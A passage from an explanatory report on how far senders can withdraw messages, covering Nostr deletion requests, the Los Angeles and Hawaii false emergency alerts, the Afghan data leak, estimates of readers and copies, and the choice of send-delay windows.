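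Nostr users send each post to several servers, called relays, instead of a home server. Relays store posts and supply them to readers' apps. Each user signs every post with a private cryptographic key. To withdraw a post, the author signs and publishes a deletion request that lists its ID. Under NIP-09, Nostr's specification for these requests, relays should delete the post or stop supplying it, and apps should hide it. Apps must first check that the same key signed both the post and the request. The signature on every Nostr post makes this check possible, whereas Usenet authors need to attach a lock in advance to get the same protection.

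ActivityPub relies on the author's server to contact the servers that hold copies of a deleted post, whereas under NIP-09, relays should keep the deletion request indefinitely and apps should pass it to relays that don't have it. A relay or phone that was offline when the author deleted the post can therefore still receive the request months later.

The deletion request is public and permanent, and it includes the ID of the post the author wanted to remove, so anyone who has kept an archive can look that post up. The archived post still has a valid signature, so the author can't plausibly claim that somebody forged it. The author also can't take back a deletion request made by mistake, because a request to delete a deletion request has no effect.

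These requests are good enough for a wrong date or a broken link, since most server operators and app developers have no reason to ignore them. They protect a secret much less well, because anyone who wants to keep a copy can use a server or app that doesn't comply.

### The Los Angeles evacuation warning

Phone alerts show the difference between cancellation and recall especially clearly. In the United States, an official writes a Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA) in commercial software, which passes it to a federal system called IPAWS. IPAWS sends it to mobile carriers, whose towers broadcast it to phones in the target area. Carriers mostly use cell broadcast, which works much like radio. Every suitable phone in range of a tower picks up the alert, so the sender never has a list of recipients.

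On 9 January 2025, as several wildfires burned around Los Angeles, county officials tried to warn people near a smaller one, the Kenneth Fire. The alert went to the entire county at 3:56 p.m., according to the county's letter to Congressman Robert Garcia (Los Angeles County, 2025). Nearly 10 million people were in the area it covered. The county's software supplier, Genasys, had failed to upload the outline of the evacuation zone, and its system didn't warn officials that the outline was missing, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025).

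Officials noticed almost at once and cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds. The county told Garcia that this should have stopped it from reaching more devices, but cancelling it did not help people whose phones had already sounded.

How much a cancellation at that point could achieve depends on how often the carriers repeat an alert. Some repeat it so that it reaches people who enter the area later. Letters that three carriers sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2021 give their intervals, which appear in the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026). If the same intervals applied in January 2025, and if the cancellation reached the carriers immediately, the effect would have been as follows:

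| Carrier | Repeats after the first transmission | What the cancellation could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | One, after 1 minute | Nothing, because the repeat had already gone out |
| AT&T | One every 60 seconds | Every repeat from the third minute on |
| T-Mobile (4G and 5G) | Six, at 5-minute intervals | All six repeats |

Even on T-Mobile, most phones that were switched on and in range would probably have received the first transmission, although the alert was cancelled in under three minutes. The cancellation mainly spared people who turned on a phone or entered the county later.

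About 20 minutes later, the county sent a second alert telling people outside the Kenneth Fire area that the warning did not apply to them. The county had no list of recipients, so it had to address phones by location again. Anyone who had since left the county or lost phone signal could miss the correction.

### Alerts that kept arriving after cancellation

Over the following days, phones kept receiving alerts when neither Genasys's software nor outside tracking systems showed any active ones. Officials called these "echo" alerts. *As Eaton blaze burned in January, officials were just as confused* (Kofsky, 2025), an ABC News report, describes text messages in which one coordinator assured a colleague that the county hadn't sent anything out. The colleague couldn't explain an alert that had arrived at 5:25 p.m. either.

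By 10 January the county was asking the FCC for help through a general email address. It was keeping no alerts active to try to control the problem, but countywide alerts had continued through the night and every attempt to stop them had failed. Having no active alerts was a serious consequence of the failed withdrawal, since people near the larger fires still needed warnings. The same day, the county began asking the state to send alerts on its behalf, an arrangement that lasted until 30 January.

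In April 2025 the county said it had been told that cell equipment that had lost power was probably coming back online and transmitting stored alerts that were no longer active. The echoes included alerts from other authorities, so the county's own software could not have been the whole cause.

Garcia's office reached a different conclusion in May. It ruled out downed cell towers and blamed network overload, long alert durations and a lack of unique message identifiers. Phones are supposed to suppress duplicates, but without an identifier to match a repeated alert with the original, a phone may treat it as new. It is less clear why equipment would transmit an alert after the county had cancelled it. Overload might have stopped some cancellations from getting through, but neither account establishes that.

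In June 2026 the FCC proposed giving every alert a universal identification number, so that equipment and phones could block duplicates more reliably. It also proposed that carriers keep sending an alert to people who newly enter the area until the emergency ends. A prompt cancellation would then be more valuable because it would stop more transmissions, but the alert would remain on every phone that had already received it.

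The wording of the original alert made both failures worse. According to the Long Beach Post (2025), it announced an evacuation warning for "your area" without naming the area, so when the targeting failed, people across the county had good reason to think they were in danger. The investigators recommended naming the places concerned, such as Calabasas and Agoura Hills. The county has also added the date and time to its templates so that recipients can recognize an old alert.

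The same precaution takes almost no effort in other broadcasts. "The Leeds office is closed on Tuesday 8 December" does far less harm than "the office is closed today" if it lands in the wrong inbox or is read on the wrong day. The precaution works even when the sender cannot change or delete the copy.

### The Hawaii missile alert

Hawaii's emergency management agency took even longer to correct a false alert after stopping it. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the agency falsely warned people across the state that a ballistic missile attack was imminent. The alert went to mobile phones and, through the separate Emergency Alert System, to radio and television.

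The agency cancelled the alert within minutes, which stopped further transmissions but sent no new message to phones. People who had already received the alert still had the warning to take shelter, and others might hear about it from frightened relatives. The agency first denied the threat publicly at 8:20, on social media. It didn't send a correction to phones and broadcasters until 8:45, according to the FCC findings in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

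Fowlkes (2018) told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that the agency had realized its mistake very quickly but had taken 38 minutes to issue a correction through the alerting system. Fowlkes headed the FCC bureau that investigated the incident. The bureau concluded that reasonable safeguards and protocols would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

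The mobile networks did not cause the delay either. The four nationwide carriers serving Hawaii each told the FCC that they had passed on the false alert and the correction within seconds of receiving them, according to Inside Towers' *Lessons Learned Over Hawaii’s False Missile Alert*. Nearly all of the 38 minutes passed before the correction reached the carriers. An agency with an approved text and someone authorized to send it could have used the same equipment to reach the public much sooner.

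The social media post at 8:20 was worth sending, but it reached a different audience from the alert. Someone who had seen the alert on a phone and was sheltering in a basement might not have been following the agency online. The alerting system that had frightened people did not carry a denial for another 25 minutes.

Deleting the alert from phones more quickly might not have solved the problem, because many people would have remembered it and wondered whether the missile was still coming. Seventeen days after the Hawaii incident, the FCC voted to require phones to keep an alert accessible for 24 hours, unless the user deletes it, so that people can check the instructions again.

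### Withdrawal by channel

The table shows the most a sender can normally expect on each channel. Whatever the channel, the sender cannot remove screenshots or copies that people have made elsewhere.

| Channel | Who holds the copies | What withdrawal reaches | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMessage | Recipients' devices | Devices with recent enough software | 2 minutes |
| SMS | Recipients' phones | Nothing | None available |
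| Signal | Recipients' devices | Devices in that chat where deletion works, but not quoted replies | 24 hours |
| WhatsApp | Recipients' devices | Copies in that chat, if the app carries out the request | About 2 days |
| Telegram | Telegram's servers and users' devices | The message in that chat, group or channel | None for people, 48 hours for bots |
| Usenet | Many independent servers | Servers that accept cancel messages | None in the standard |
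| Mastodon | Many independent servers | Servers that receive the request and comply | None in the standard |
| Nostr | Relays and readers' apps | Relays and apps that receive the request and comply | None in the standard |
| US phone alerts | Phones that were in the broadcast area | Future transmissions only | Until the carriers finish repeating the alert |

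## Estimating how many people have already read or copied it

A sender who knows how many people received a message, and how long ago, can roughly estimate how many have read or copied it. Nobody can count them exactly in the first minutes after a mistake, but a rough estimate is often enough to decide whether to attempt a recall and how urgently readers need a correction.

### Copies that people make

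Anyone who can see a message can take a screenshot of it, and on most channels the sender never finds out. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) reports that some people do this because they expect the author to delete the post. The actor Charlie Sheen once posted his phone number on Twitter and removed it almost immediately, but other users had already captured and shared it. The British royal family's account called Princess Eugenie's fiancé, Jack Brooksbank, "Mr. Jacksbrook". The post was deleted and later republished with the right name, but a screenshot of the mistake still circulated.

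Zaki and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that a quick deletion can fail but not how often it does. The researchers also found a tweet that someone had posted on Instagram as a screenshot and someone else had then put in a Facebook post. The person who wrote the tweet could delete the original but not the copies.

Screenshots can also be fake. Zaki and colleagues describe a screenshot of a tweet that Natalia Solenkova, a Florida doctor, never wrote. Many people harassed her online because of it. Once a sender has deleted the real message, readers can't compare a doctored version with it, so it is worth saving an exact copy, with the time of sending, before starting a recall.

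Recipients can also forward an email, and "reply all" can multiply copies even faster. In September 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence exposed the names and email addresses of 250 Afghan interpreters to one another in a single email. Computer Weekly reported that many of them replied to everybody, potentially revealing where they were and details of their cases. Each reply went to about 250 people, so if 20 people replied, they would have created roughly 5,000 more emails, which the ministry could not recall because it had not sent them.

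### Copies that software makes

A phone may show the first lines of a message on its lock screen as soon as it arrives. The security company Bitdefender says WhatsApp's "Delete for Everyone" cannot erase these previews or any screenshots, downloaded media or existing backups. Android phones can also keep a log of past notifications. That's Nonsense's *Researchers discover method of accessing deleted WhatsApp messages* explains that recipients could use this log to read a message after its sender deleted it.

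The law requires some organizations to keep their email. Brokers in the United States, for example, must preserve business emails for at least three years. A broker's archive will therefore keep its copy of a mistaken email even if the broker is willing to delete it.

Software also reads messages on arrival. Security scanners open attachments and follow links to check for malware, sometimes before the recipient sees the message. An AI assistant may summarize new mail for its user, and deleting the original may not delete the summary. Trading firms run programs that read company announcements and place orders within seconds. A false profit warning can therefore cause trades before anyone has read it, and withdrawing the warning does not reverse them.

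Archives such as the Wayback Machine and archive.is save copies of public web pages, often at a reader's request. *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media* (2018) checked whether the original pages behind archive links shared on Twitter were still online. The originals were unavailable for 24 percent of archive.is links and 51 percent of Wayback Machine links. These figures somewhat overstate deletion because they also count pages whose servers were faulty or too slow to answer.

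On Reddit the shares were much lower, at 7 and 11 percent. Automated accounts there archived links regardless of content, so most of what they saved was in no danger of disappearing. A post can therefore end up in an archive even if no person found it interesting.

Archives also miss a lot. Zheng and Weigle (2024) found in *Examining the Challenges in Archiving Instagram* that the Wayback Machine's captures of Instagram account pages began leading to a login page in August 2019. A sender should search the main archives for a withdrawn post, but finding nothing there doesn't prove that nobody kept a copy.

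### How soon people open email

Let F(t) be the share of recipients who have read a message by time t after delivery. It depends on how many people will ever read the message and on how quickly those people get to it. If a is the share who will ever read it, and G(t) is the fraction of those readers who have done so by time t, then

F(t) = a × G(t)

*Modeling Time to Open of Emails with a Latent State* (Sinha, Vinay and Singh, 2018) measured whether and when about two million people opened marketing emails, following each email for ten days. Recipients opened about 8 percent of the emails. About 43 percent of those openings came within three hours, 57 percent within six and 74 percent within twelve.

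Few people open marketing emails, so 8 percent is too low for most other broadcasts. Open rates also vary within marketing. *An RNN-Survival Model to Decide Email Send Times* (Singh, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) reports that customers of an online retailer opened 20.8 percent of 74.5 million emails. The table applies the timing from the first study to both rates, and to an invented rate of 70 percent for an announcement that employees have reason to read.

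| Time since delivery | Readers out of 10,000 if 8% ever open it | If 20.8% ever open it | If 70% ever open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 340 | 890 | 3,010 |
| 6 hours | 460 | 1,190 | 3,990 |
| 12 hours | 590 | 1,540 | 5,180 |
| 10 days | 800 | 2,080 | 7,000 |

The first figure may be too low. Sinha and colleagues also plot the share of emails still unopened over time, and that curve implies about 5 percent of recipients had opened the email within three hours, or 500 of 10,000. The last column may be too low too, because employees at their desks probably open a message from management sooner than shoppers open an advertisement.

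The data are less helpful for the many senders who notice a mistake within minutes. If openings were spread evenly over the first three hours, 2.4 percent of them would come in the first ten minutes. That would be 19 readers out of 10,000 at the lowest rate in the table and 167 at the highest. The true numbers are probably larger, because openings tend to come early. For an important company announcement, 2 percent after ten minutes is a reasonable guess, though it may be low.

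Another weakness in the data is that software can open emails too. Singh and colleagues excluded customers' data where someone had apparently opened one email more than ten times, assuming that software was responsible. This filter would have missed a scanner that opened each email once. The data can also undercount readers. Mailing services usually detect an opening when the recipient's mail program loads a tiny image, so they miss people whose programs block images.

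An organization that sends regular newsletters has better evidence in its own records, especially those for mailings sent at a similar hour to similar people. Phone alerts need a separate estimate because they make a noise to get attention. The sender should assume that most people near their phones looked within a minute or so.

The sender's delay matters just as much. In *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy*, Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020) asked 191 people in Europe and the United States about deleting social media posts. Participants said that 24 percent of their deletions came within two minutes of posting and about 35 percent came after more than a week. Many of the late deletions were of posts that had gone out of date, so the survey doesn't measure how long people take to spot an error. But if a sender waits a week to recall an email, nearly everyone who was going to read it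 will have done so.

### The chance that nobody has read it

If a message goes to N people, the expected number of readers by time t is N × F(t). If each recipient reads independently of the others, the chance that nobody has read it is

(1 − F(t))^N

Suppose each recipient independently has a 2 percent chance of having read the message. The chance that nobody has read it is 98 percent with one recipient and about 13 percent with 100. With 10,000 recipients, it is practically zero, and the sender should expect about 200 readers.

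For some messages, one reader is enough to do all the damage. A company might email its plan for a takeover bid to a long list that accidentally includes the director of the target company. Once that director has read the plan, recalling the other copies achieves very little. If the sender doesn't know which recipient is dangerous, the chance that this person hasn't read the message yet is still 98 percent after ten minutes, so a recall is well worth trying. Recalling a message sent to many people is nearly worthless only when any one of them would do the harm after reading it.

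In other cases, the harm grows with each reader. If a charity emails its donors the wrong bank details, each donor who reads the email may send money to a stranger. If a fraction a of the donors would eventually have read the email, a recall that removed every copy at time t would prevent N × (a − F(t)) readings. With a at 70 percent, that is 10,000 × (0.70 − 0.02) = 6,800. The recall would prevent at most N × (1 − F(t)) readings, or 9,800 in this example, if every donor would eventually have read the email.

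In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 recipients inside and outside its own mail system, the recall deleted only 63 percent of the copies. If the people whose copies it deleted read their mail at the same rate as everyone else, the recall would keep about 4,300 of them from reading the message. That is a large benefit, even though 200 people had read the message before the recall and about 2,500 more would read it afterwards.

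### The chance that somebody has copied it

For a secret, the usual worry is that a recipient passes it to someone outside the list. Suppose that each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever copying the message. The chance of at least one copy is 1 − 0.999^N:

- With 10 recipients, it is 1 percent.
- With 1,000 recipients, it is 63 percent.
- With 10,000 recipients, it is over 99.99 percent.

These figures apply if the sender leaves the message where it is. A quick recall improves them, because people normally copy a message only after reading it. If q is the chance that a reader makes a copy before the recall, the chance that at least one person has done so is

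1 − (1 − q × F(t))^N

For 10,000 recipients, this gives:

| Share who have read it | If 1 reader in 1,000 copies | If 1 reader in 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 10% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99.99% |

The expected number of copies is N × F(t) × q, where N is the number of recipients, F(t) is the fraction who have read the message by time t, and q is the chance that a reader copies it. When the expected number is three, the chance that no one has copied the message is about 5 percent. A fast recall of a dull message will probably come before anyone has copied it, even on a very large list. If the message is something people want to share, someone will probably have copied it by the time 200 people have read it.

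Acting quickly helps much less with automatic copies, because a forwarding rule or an archive copies the message on arrival, whether or not the recipient has read it. By the first calculation, if 1 mailbox in 1,000 forwards everything to an outside address, a list of 10,000 almost certainly contains at least one such mailbox.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The formulas assume that recipients act independently, but they don't. A message sent at 2:50 a.m. may still be unread at 3:00, regardless of the formula's estimate, while at 9 a.m. thousands may open it within minutes. Someone who would have ignored an email from head office until Friday will look for it at once if three colleagues ask whether it is true.

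If the sender has the right value of F(t), this dependence doesn't change the expected number of readers, but it does change the chance that there are none. In an extreme case, 10,000 people might all read a message together or not at all, with a 2 percent chance that they have done so by now. The expected number of readers is still 200, but the chance that nobody has read it is 98 percent instead of practically zero. Real audiences are somewhere between this extreme and full independence, and for a large one in working hours the formula is probably close enough.

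The content of a message matters even more, but an average across messages can hide its effect. Suppose nobody copies nine of every ten messages, but each recipient of the tenth has a 1 in 100 chance of copying it. The average chance is then 1 in 1,000, the figure used above, yet the tenth message is practically certain to leak from a list of 10,000. An organization that has sent hundreds of newsletters without a leak has therefore learned little about what will happen when it sends a list of redundancies. Amazon's premature layoff message, for example, reached reporters the same evening.

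It makes sense to choose q for each message, with a high value if the message mentions layoffs, pay, a well-known person or anything a journalist would want. Nobody has good measurements of q, so it is safer to try two values, as in the table, and see whether the decision changes.

### Forwarding to new readers

People who receive a forwarded copy may forward it again. Suppose that each reader passes the message to r new people on average, and that all of them read it. Starting with N readers, the total is

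N + N × r + N × r² + … = N / (1 − r)

If each reader passes the message to an average of r = 0.2 new people, 10,000 readers pass it to 2,000, who pass it to 400, who pass it to 80, and so on, for a total of 12,500 readers. The total would be 20,000 at r = 0.5 and 100,000 at r = 0.9. The formula fails if r is 1 or more, because each round is at least as large as the one before and the message keeps spreading until there are no new people to reach.

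A recall reduces forwarding as well as reading. If it succeeds after only 200 people have read the message, and r is 0.2, forwarding will still bring the message to about 50 more people, for an eventual total of about 250.

Forwarding is also very uneven. An average of 0.2 could mean that one reader in five forwards the message to one friend, or that one reader in 5,000 posts it to a group of 1,000. In the second case, most messages sent to small audiences would go no further, but a few would spread to a much larger group.

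### The Afghan resettlement spreadsheet

The most serious recent example of onward copying in Britain began with an email to one person outside the government, but the copying took place in the same way as after a broadcast. On 22 February 2022 an official emailed a spreadsheet of Afghans who had applied to move to the United Kingdom, many because they had worked with British forces. The official thought it held about 150 records, according to IDM's *Afghan Data Breach Report Exposes Systemic Failures*. It actually had 33,345 lines with the details of about 18,700 applicants, according to the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025).

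The recipient, an Afghan living in the United Kingdom, passed the data to others, including people in Afghanistan, according to the BBC's *MoD offered to speed up resettlement case of Afghan*. One of them, whose application had failed, posted some of it on Facebook and indicated that he could release the rest.

The Ministry of Defence learned of the leak from that post on 14 August 2023, almost 18 months after the email. The post went to a group of about 1,300 people interested in the resettlement scheme. It named only a few applicants and disappeared three days later, according to the Court of Appeal judgment in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* (Vos, Singh and Warby, 2024). By then a Daily Mail journalist had heard about the leak from several sources.

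With one original recipient and r = 0.2, the forwarding formula predicts 1.25 readers. It fails here because the spreadsheet was unusually valuable to the people it reached. Applicants wanted to know whether they were on it, and it gave at least one man influence over the government. The BBC understands that officials offered to review his rejected application quickly when they asked him to take the post down.

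Even after years of investigation, the government could not say how widely the spreadsheet had circulated. The High Court judgment that ended the secrecy, *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* (Chamberlain, 2025), includes a review by Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant. Rimmer found no clear evidence that the Taliban had the spreadsheet and thought it might have spread much less than officials had feared. But he wrote that nobody would ever be able to establish with absolute certainty that the breach was contained.

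The estimate was difficult partly because many more people knew about the file than had it. The law firm Barings had 667 clients who believed the breach affected them, including 154 in Afghanistan. Rimmer took this as evidence that news of the breach was circulating, though not necessarily the data. The same distinction is useful after an ordinary leak. If 50 people mention an email on a chat service, they may all have heard about it from one colleague who has it.

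Because the government could not rule out the worst case, it set up a secret resettlement scheme for people the leak had put at risk who did not qualify under other schemes. By July 2025 the ministry estimated that 7,355 people were eligible and that the scheme would cost about £850 million. Rimmer concluded that the scheme might be out of proportion to the extra danger, since the Taliban already had payroll, medical and biometric records from the former Afghan government. A private company will rarely face such stakes, but it may also have to warn everybody affected by a leak because it can't find out who has the data.

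### Whether a withdrawal draws attention

In the survey by Minaei and colleagues, 51 percent of participants felt that a deleted post was sensitive, damaging or embarrassing to its owner. Yet the most common reason they gave for deleting their own posts was that the posts were no longer relevant. Of the 54 participants who knew that someone had noticed one of their deletions, nine reported that this had caused discomfort.

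Services such as Politwoops, for Twitter, and Removeddit, for Reddit, have collected deleted posts, and a French Twitter account republished posts that public figures and ordinary users had removed. *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms* (2020) reports that Twitter notified outside developers of each deletion so that they could remove the post from their own databases. This unintentionally made collecting easier, because a collector could use the same notices to identify posts to keep.

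One defence is to delete everything on a schedule, for example after 30 days, so that no single deletion stands out. Minaei and colleagues point out that this also destroys posts the owner wanted to keep. Nor does it help with an urgent mistake, because the sender can't wait for the scheduled date.

It is less clear whether a recall notice makes ordinary recipients more likely to find or copy a message. Daily News' *Reddit's clever trick to remove 'you deleted this message' notifications on WhatsApp* (2025) describes the curiosity that the app's notice provokes, but only as a familiar experience. *Careless Whisper* (2024), a security study of messaging apps, found that deleting a message usually triggers no notification on the recipient's phone. Many recipients may therefore not see the notice until they next open the chat.

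The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information draws more attention to it. *Censorship is Futile* (2014) discusses many examples involving governments, but acknowledges that the effect does not always appear. The famous cases are also a biased sample because they exclude withdrawals that nobody noticed.

The evidence from the Afghan case is mixed. In September 2023 the High Court banned anyone from revealing the leak or the ban itself. Several journalists knew about both, but Chamberlain noted that no media mentioned the matter during the nearly two years the order was in force. Rimmer nevertheless thought it possible that such an extraordinary order, together with the resettlement scheme, had made the spreadsheet seem more valuable than it was. A court order is very different from an email recall, and none of this research compared recipients who saw a recall notice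 with recipients who did not. There is too little evidence to estimate the size of a recall notice's effect.

A sender can still work out how large the effect would have to be to make a recall backfire. Without a recall, the expected number of copies is N × a × q, where q is now the chance that a reader ever makes a copy. Suppose a recall removes every original at time t, but the notice raises that chance to q′ among people who have already read the message. The expected number of copies is then N × F(t) × q′. The recall does more harm than good only if

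q′ / q > a / F(t)

If 70 percent of recipients would eventually read the message and 2 percent have done so, the notice would have to make readers 35 times as likely to copy it, which seems very unlikely. If 50 percent have already read it, the notice would only have to make them 1.4 times as likely, which is easy to imagine when the message is embarrassing. Fear of drawing attention is therefore a poor reason to hold back a recall in the first few minutes, but a reasonable one the next day.

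## Holding a message before it goes out

During a delay window, the sender's system keeps the message in a queue, and the sender can cancel it no matter which mail service the recipients use. A cancelled message leaves no copies for anyone to read or forward. But many delay windows last only seconds, and people often take much longer to notice a serious mistake.

### What "undo send" does

"Undo send" only delays sending a message by a few seconds and can't retrieve it once it's sent. If a Gmail user clicks Undo during the delay, the message becomes a draft again. Closing Gmail during the delay doesn't stop the message, as Google (2009) explained when it launched the feature.

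Gmail users can choose a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds in which to cancel a message, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns the university's Gmail users that they cannot recall a message after that. Outlook allows up to 10 seconds, according to Pentyala (2024), in *outlook undo mail sending*, though the limit may differ between versions. The new Outlook for Mac allows up to 120 seconds, according to Microsoft's *Undo Send in Outlook for Mac*.

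Holding an ordinary email for longer does almost no harm, so most people should choose the longest window. They have to do this in advance, because changing the setting does not affect a message that has already gone out.

### Longer holds

Classic Outlook, the older Windows version, can delay all outgoing mail by up to two hours with a deferral rule. Each message waits in the Outbox, where the sender can still edit or delete it. The new Outlook for Windows had no such rule in September 2025, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum (Microsoft Q&A, 2025). An organization that relies on deferral rules should check that they still work after an upgrade.

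Both versions let the sender schedule a single email for a chosen time. A calendar invitation revealed Amazon's layoffs a day early. If that invitation was a reminder to send the layoff email, scheduling the email would have made the reminder unnecessary. However, a scheduled message can become false before it goes out. If a school schedules "we are open today" for 6 a.m. and it snows overnight, somebody has to remember to cancel the message.

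An organization can also have a moderator approve messages to a distribution list. Exchange holds each message until a moderator accepts or rejects it. The check covers only messages sent to the list's address, so a sender who pastes in 5,000 individual addresses avoids it. Moderators' own messages normally skip approval, so the people who write to the list most often have no second reader. Since Amazon's mistake was a calendar invitation, it is worth testing whether the hold applies to invitations too.

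An office can also require a second person's approval without using software to enforce it. After the UK Ministry of Defence exposed the addresses of Afghan applicants in 2021, it adopted a "second pair of eyes" policy for its resettlement team, according to the ICO (2023), Britain's data-protection regulator. One member of staff had to check another's email before it went to several outside recipients.

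These methods differ in what happens if everyone forgets about the message:

| Method | Length of the hold | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Undo send in Gmail | 5 to 30 seconds | The message goes out |
| Undo send in Outlook | Up to 10 seconds, or 120 on a Mac | The message goes out |
| Deferral rule in classic Outlook | Up to 2 hours | The message goes out |
| Scheduled sending | Until the chosen time | The message goes out |
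| Moderated list | Until a moderator decides | The message does not go out |
| Approval by a colleague | Until the colleague decides | The message should not go out |

Approval is safer for a message that could reveal a secret, because a distracted reviewer delays it instead of letting it through. A timed hold is better for a routine notice that people need by a certain hour.

### How long people take to notice a mistake

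There seem to be no published measurements of how quickly senders notice mistakes in mass emails. The closest evidence comes from deleted social media posts and cancelled hospital orders.

In Minaei and colleagues' survey about deleted posts, participants reported making 24 percent of their deletions within two minutes of posting. Deletions made two minutes to an hour, an hour to a day, and a day to a week after posting each made up 11 to 16 percent. If we exclude deletions made after the first week, when many of the posts had gone out of date, about 37 percent of the rest came within two minutes and 54 to 62 percent within an hour.

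Xu, Burchfiel and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of Regret in Bullying Tweets*, observed deletions directly instead of asking people to remember them. They collected tweets about bullying and checked whether each was still online after 5 minutes, 20 minutes, 80 minutes and so on. Of the 311,237 tweets whose status was clear, 22,241 had disappeared within about two weeks.

The number of deletions per minute was roughly proportional to 1/t, where t is the time since posting. A tweet was therefore about half as likely to disappear in the minute after its tenth as in the minute after its fifth. Adding up a rate of c/t between times a and b gives

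c × ln(b / a)

The number of deletions between two times depends only on the ratio of those times. About as many deletions should therefore come between 5 and 20 minutes as between 20 and 80 minutes, or between 80 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes. Each further improvement in catching mistakes requires a much longer hold than the last.

Xu and colleagues also found that people were most likely to delete tweets they had written late at night, possibly because tired people judge consequences badly. Someone who writes a broadcast late at night can usually wait until morning to send it.

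Hospital orders are a useful comparison because a doctor who cancels one quickly has often made a mistake. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of electronic orders at a large American health system. Clinicians cancelled 385,965 of 21.4 million orders, or 1.8 percent, within 30 minutes. In a separate analysis of cancellations within 12 hours of the order, more than half came in the first 30 minutes.

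Not all of these orders were mistakes, since a patient's condition can change. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) describes a study in which 66 percent of the medication orders that doctors stopped within 45 minutes had been inappropriate. In another study it reviews, clinicians marked orders as erroneous after a median of about 23 minutes.

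Undo-send windows are short compared with these times. Google launched the feature with a five-second window, on the theory that it would catch most regrettable emails. Five seconds may be enough to catch most missing attachments, which people often remember as they press Send. But Minaei and colleagues cite an earlier study of Twitter in which only 22 percent of deletions came within a minute. If mass emails are similar, Gmail's 30 seconds would catch less than a quarter of the mistakes that senders eventually notice. A hold of 30 minutes to an hour might catch about half.

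Even these estimates may be too high for a hold, because all the posts were already public. Some people probably deleted a post only after a friend objected, and nobody can object to a message still in a queue. People may also be slower to regret what they write online. *i read my Twitter the next morning and was astonished*, a survey of 1,221 Twitter users, found that they became aware of regrets more slowly than people who regretted something they had said in person. None of these studies can count mistakes that nobody noticed.

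### Choosing how long to hold

Let p be the chance that a message contains a serious error, G(h) the chance of catching that error during a hold of length h, and L the loss if the message goes out. The hold is worthwhile if

p × G(h) × L > the cost of the hold

The following numbers are illustrative. If p is 1 in 500 and L is $200,000, errors cost an average of $400 per send without a hold. A 30-second window that catches 5 percent of them saves $20 per send. A one-hour review that catches 60 percent saves $240.

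The 30-second window costs almost nothing. If the review costs $80 in staff time and delay, its net benefit is $160, so it is the better choice. If p were 1 in 5,000, the review would save only $24, less than its cost. The review breaks even when p is 1 in 1,500.

L is the loss that would remain after the sender's best attempt at recall and correction. Suppose a company announces the wrong date for a conference, and a prompt correction would reduce a $200,000 loss to $20,000. The review then saves only $24 per send. If the same company leaks a list of redundancies, a correction recovers nothing and L stays at $200,000. Holding the redundancy list for an hour makes sense even if the company sends conference dates after 30 seconds.

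An organization can estimate p from the number of serious corrections it has had to send. Three corrections in 1,500 mailings would give an estimate of 1 in 500. With so few events, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 170. The review would then save between about $50 and $700 per send, which may or may not cover its $80 cost. For comparison, three studies in the literature review by Garrod and colleagues found that clinicians marked between 210 and 490 medication orders in every 100,000 as errors, or about 1 in 480 to 1 in 200. Most of those errors would have cost far less than $200,000.

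The 1/t pattern helps with choosing the length of a hold. Suppose that making a hold four times as long catches another 10 percent of errors. With an average loss of $400 per send, each extension saves $40, but the extra delay grows quickly:

| Extension of the hold | Extra delay | Saving per send | Saving per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 20 minutes | 15 minutes | $40 | $2.67 |
| From 20 to 80 minutes | 60 minutes | $40 | $0.67 |
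| From 80 to 320 minutes | 240 minutes | $40 | $0.17 |

If each minute of delay costs $1, the extension to 20 minutes is worthwhile but the extension to 80 is not. The best length lies between them. If a minute of delay costs c dollars, it is

h = p × L × k / c

where k is 0.10 / ln 4, or about 0.072. With these numbers, h is about 29 minutes. Doubling the possible loss doubles the best length, and so does halving the cost of delay.

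Software could in principle pick out the messages that need a longer hold, but their text may not contain enough information. Xu and colleagues trained a program to predict which tweets users would delete. It was right 61 percent of the time on a sample in which guessing would have scored 50 percent, and they judged this too inaccurate for practical use. Current AI models process text far better, but a draft alone still doesn't show whether the employees it describes as informed have heard the news.

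### When nobody looks during the hold

A timed hold catches an error only if someone rereads the message or has second thoughts before it goes out. In one of the hospital studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, doctors said they usually noticed their errors when they looked over the order after signing it. Another study linked more than 80 percent of orders for the wrong patient to interruptions. Someone who has just sent a broadcast is likely to move on to the next task, so it helps to include rereading the message on a checklist.

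A second check is most useful when the sender views the message as recipients will see it. The sender can send a copy to their own phone, open every link and attachment, and compare the number of recipients with the number they expected. Rereading the draft on the same screen is less likely to reveal a broken link or the wrong mailing list.

A general reminder to think again may do little. Twitter tried a prompt asking people to reconsider before they posted a potentially offensive tweet. According to *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), the prompt reduced offensive content but did not significantly change how many tweets people later deleted. It was about offensive language, so it may not have helped with posts people regretted for other reasons. A checklist for a broadcast should, like that prompt, name the faults to look for.

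### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

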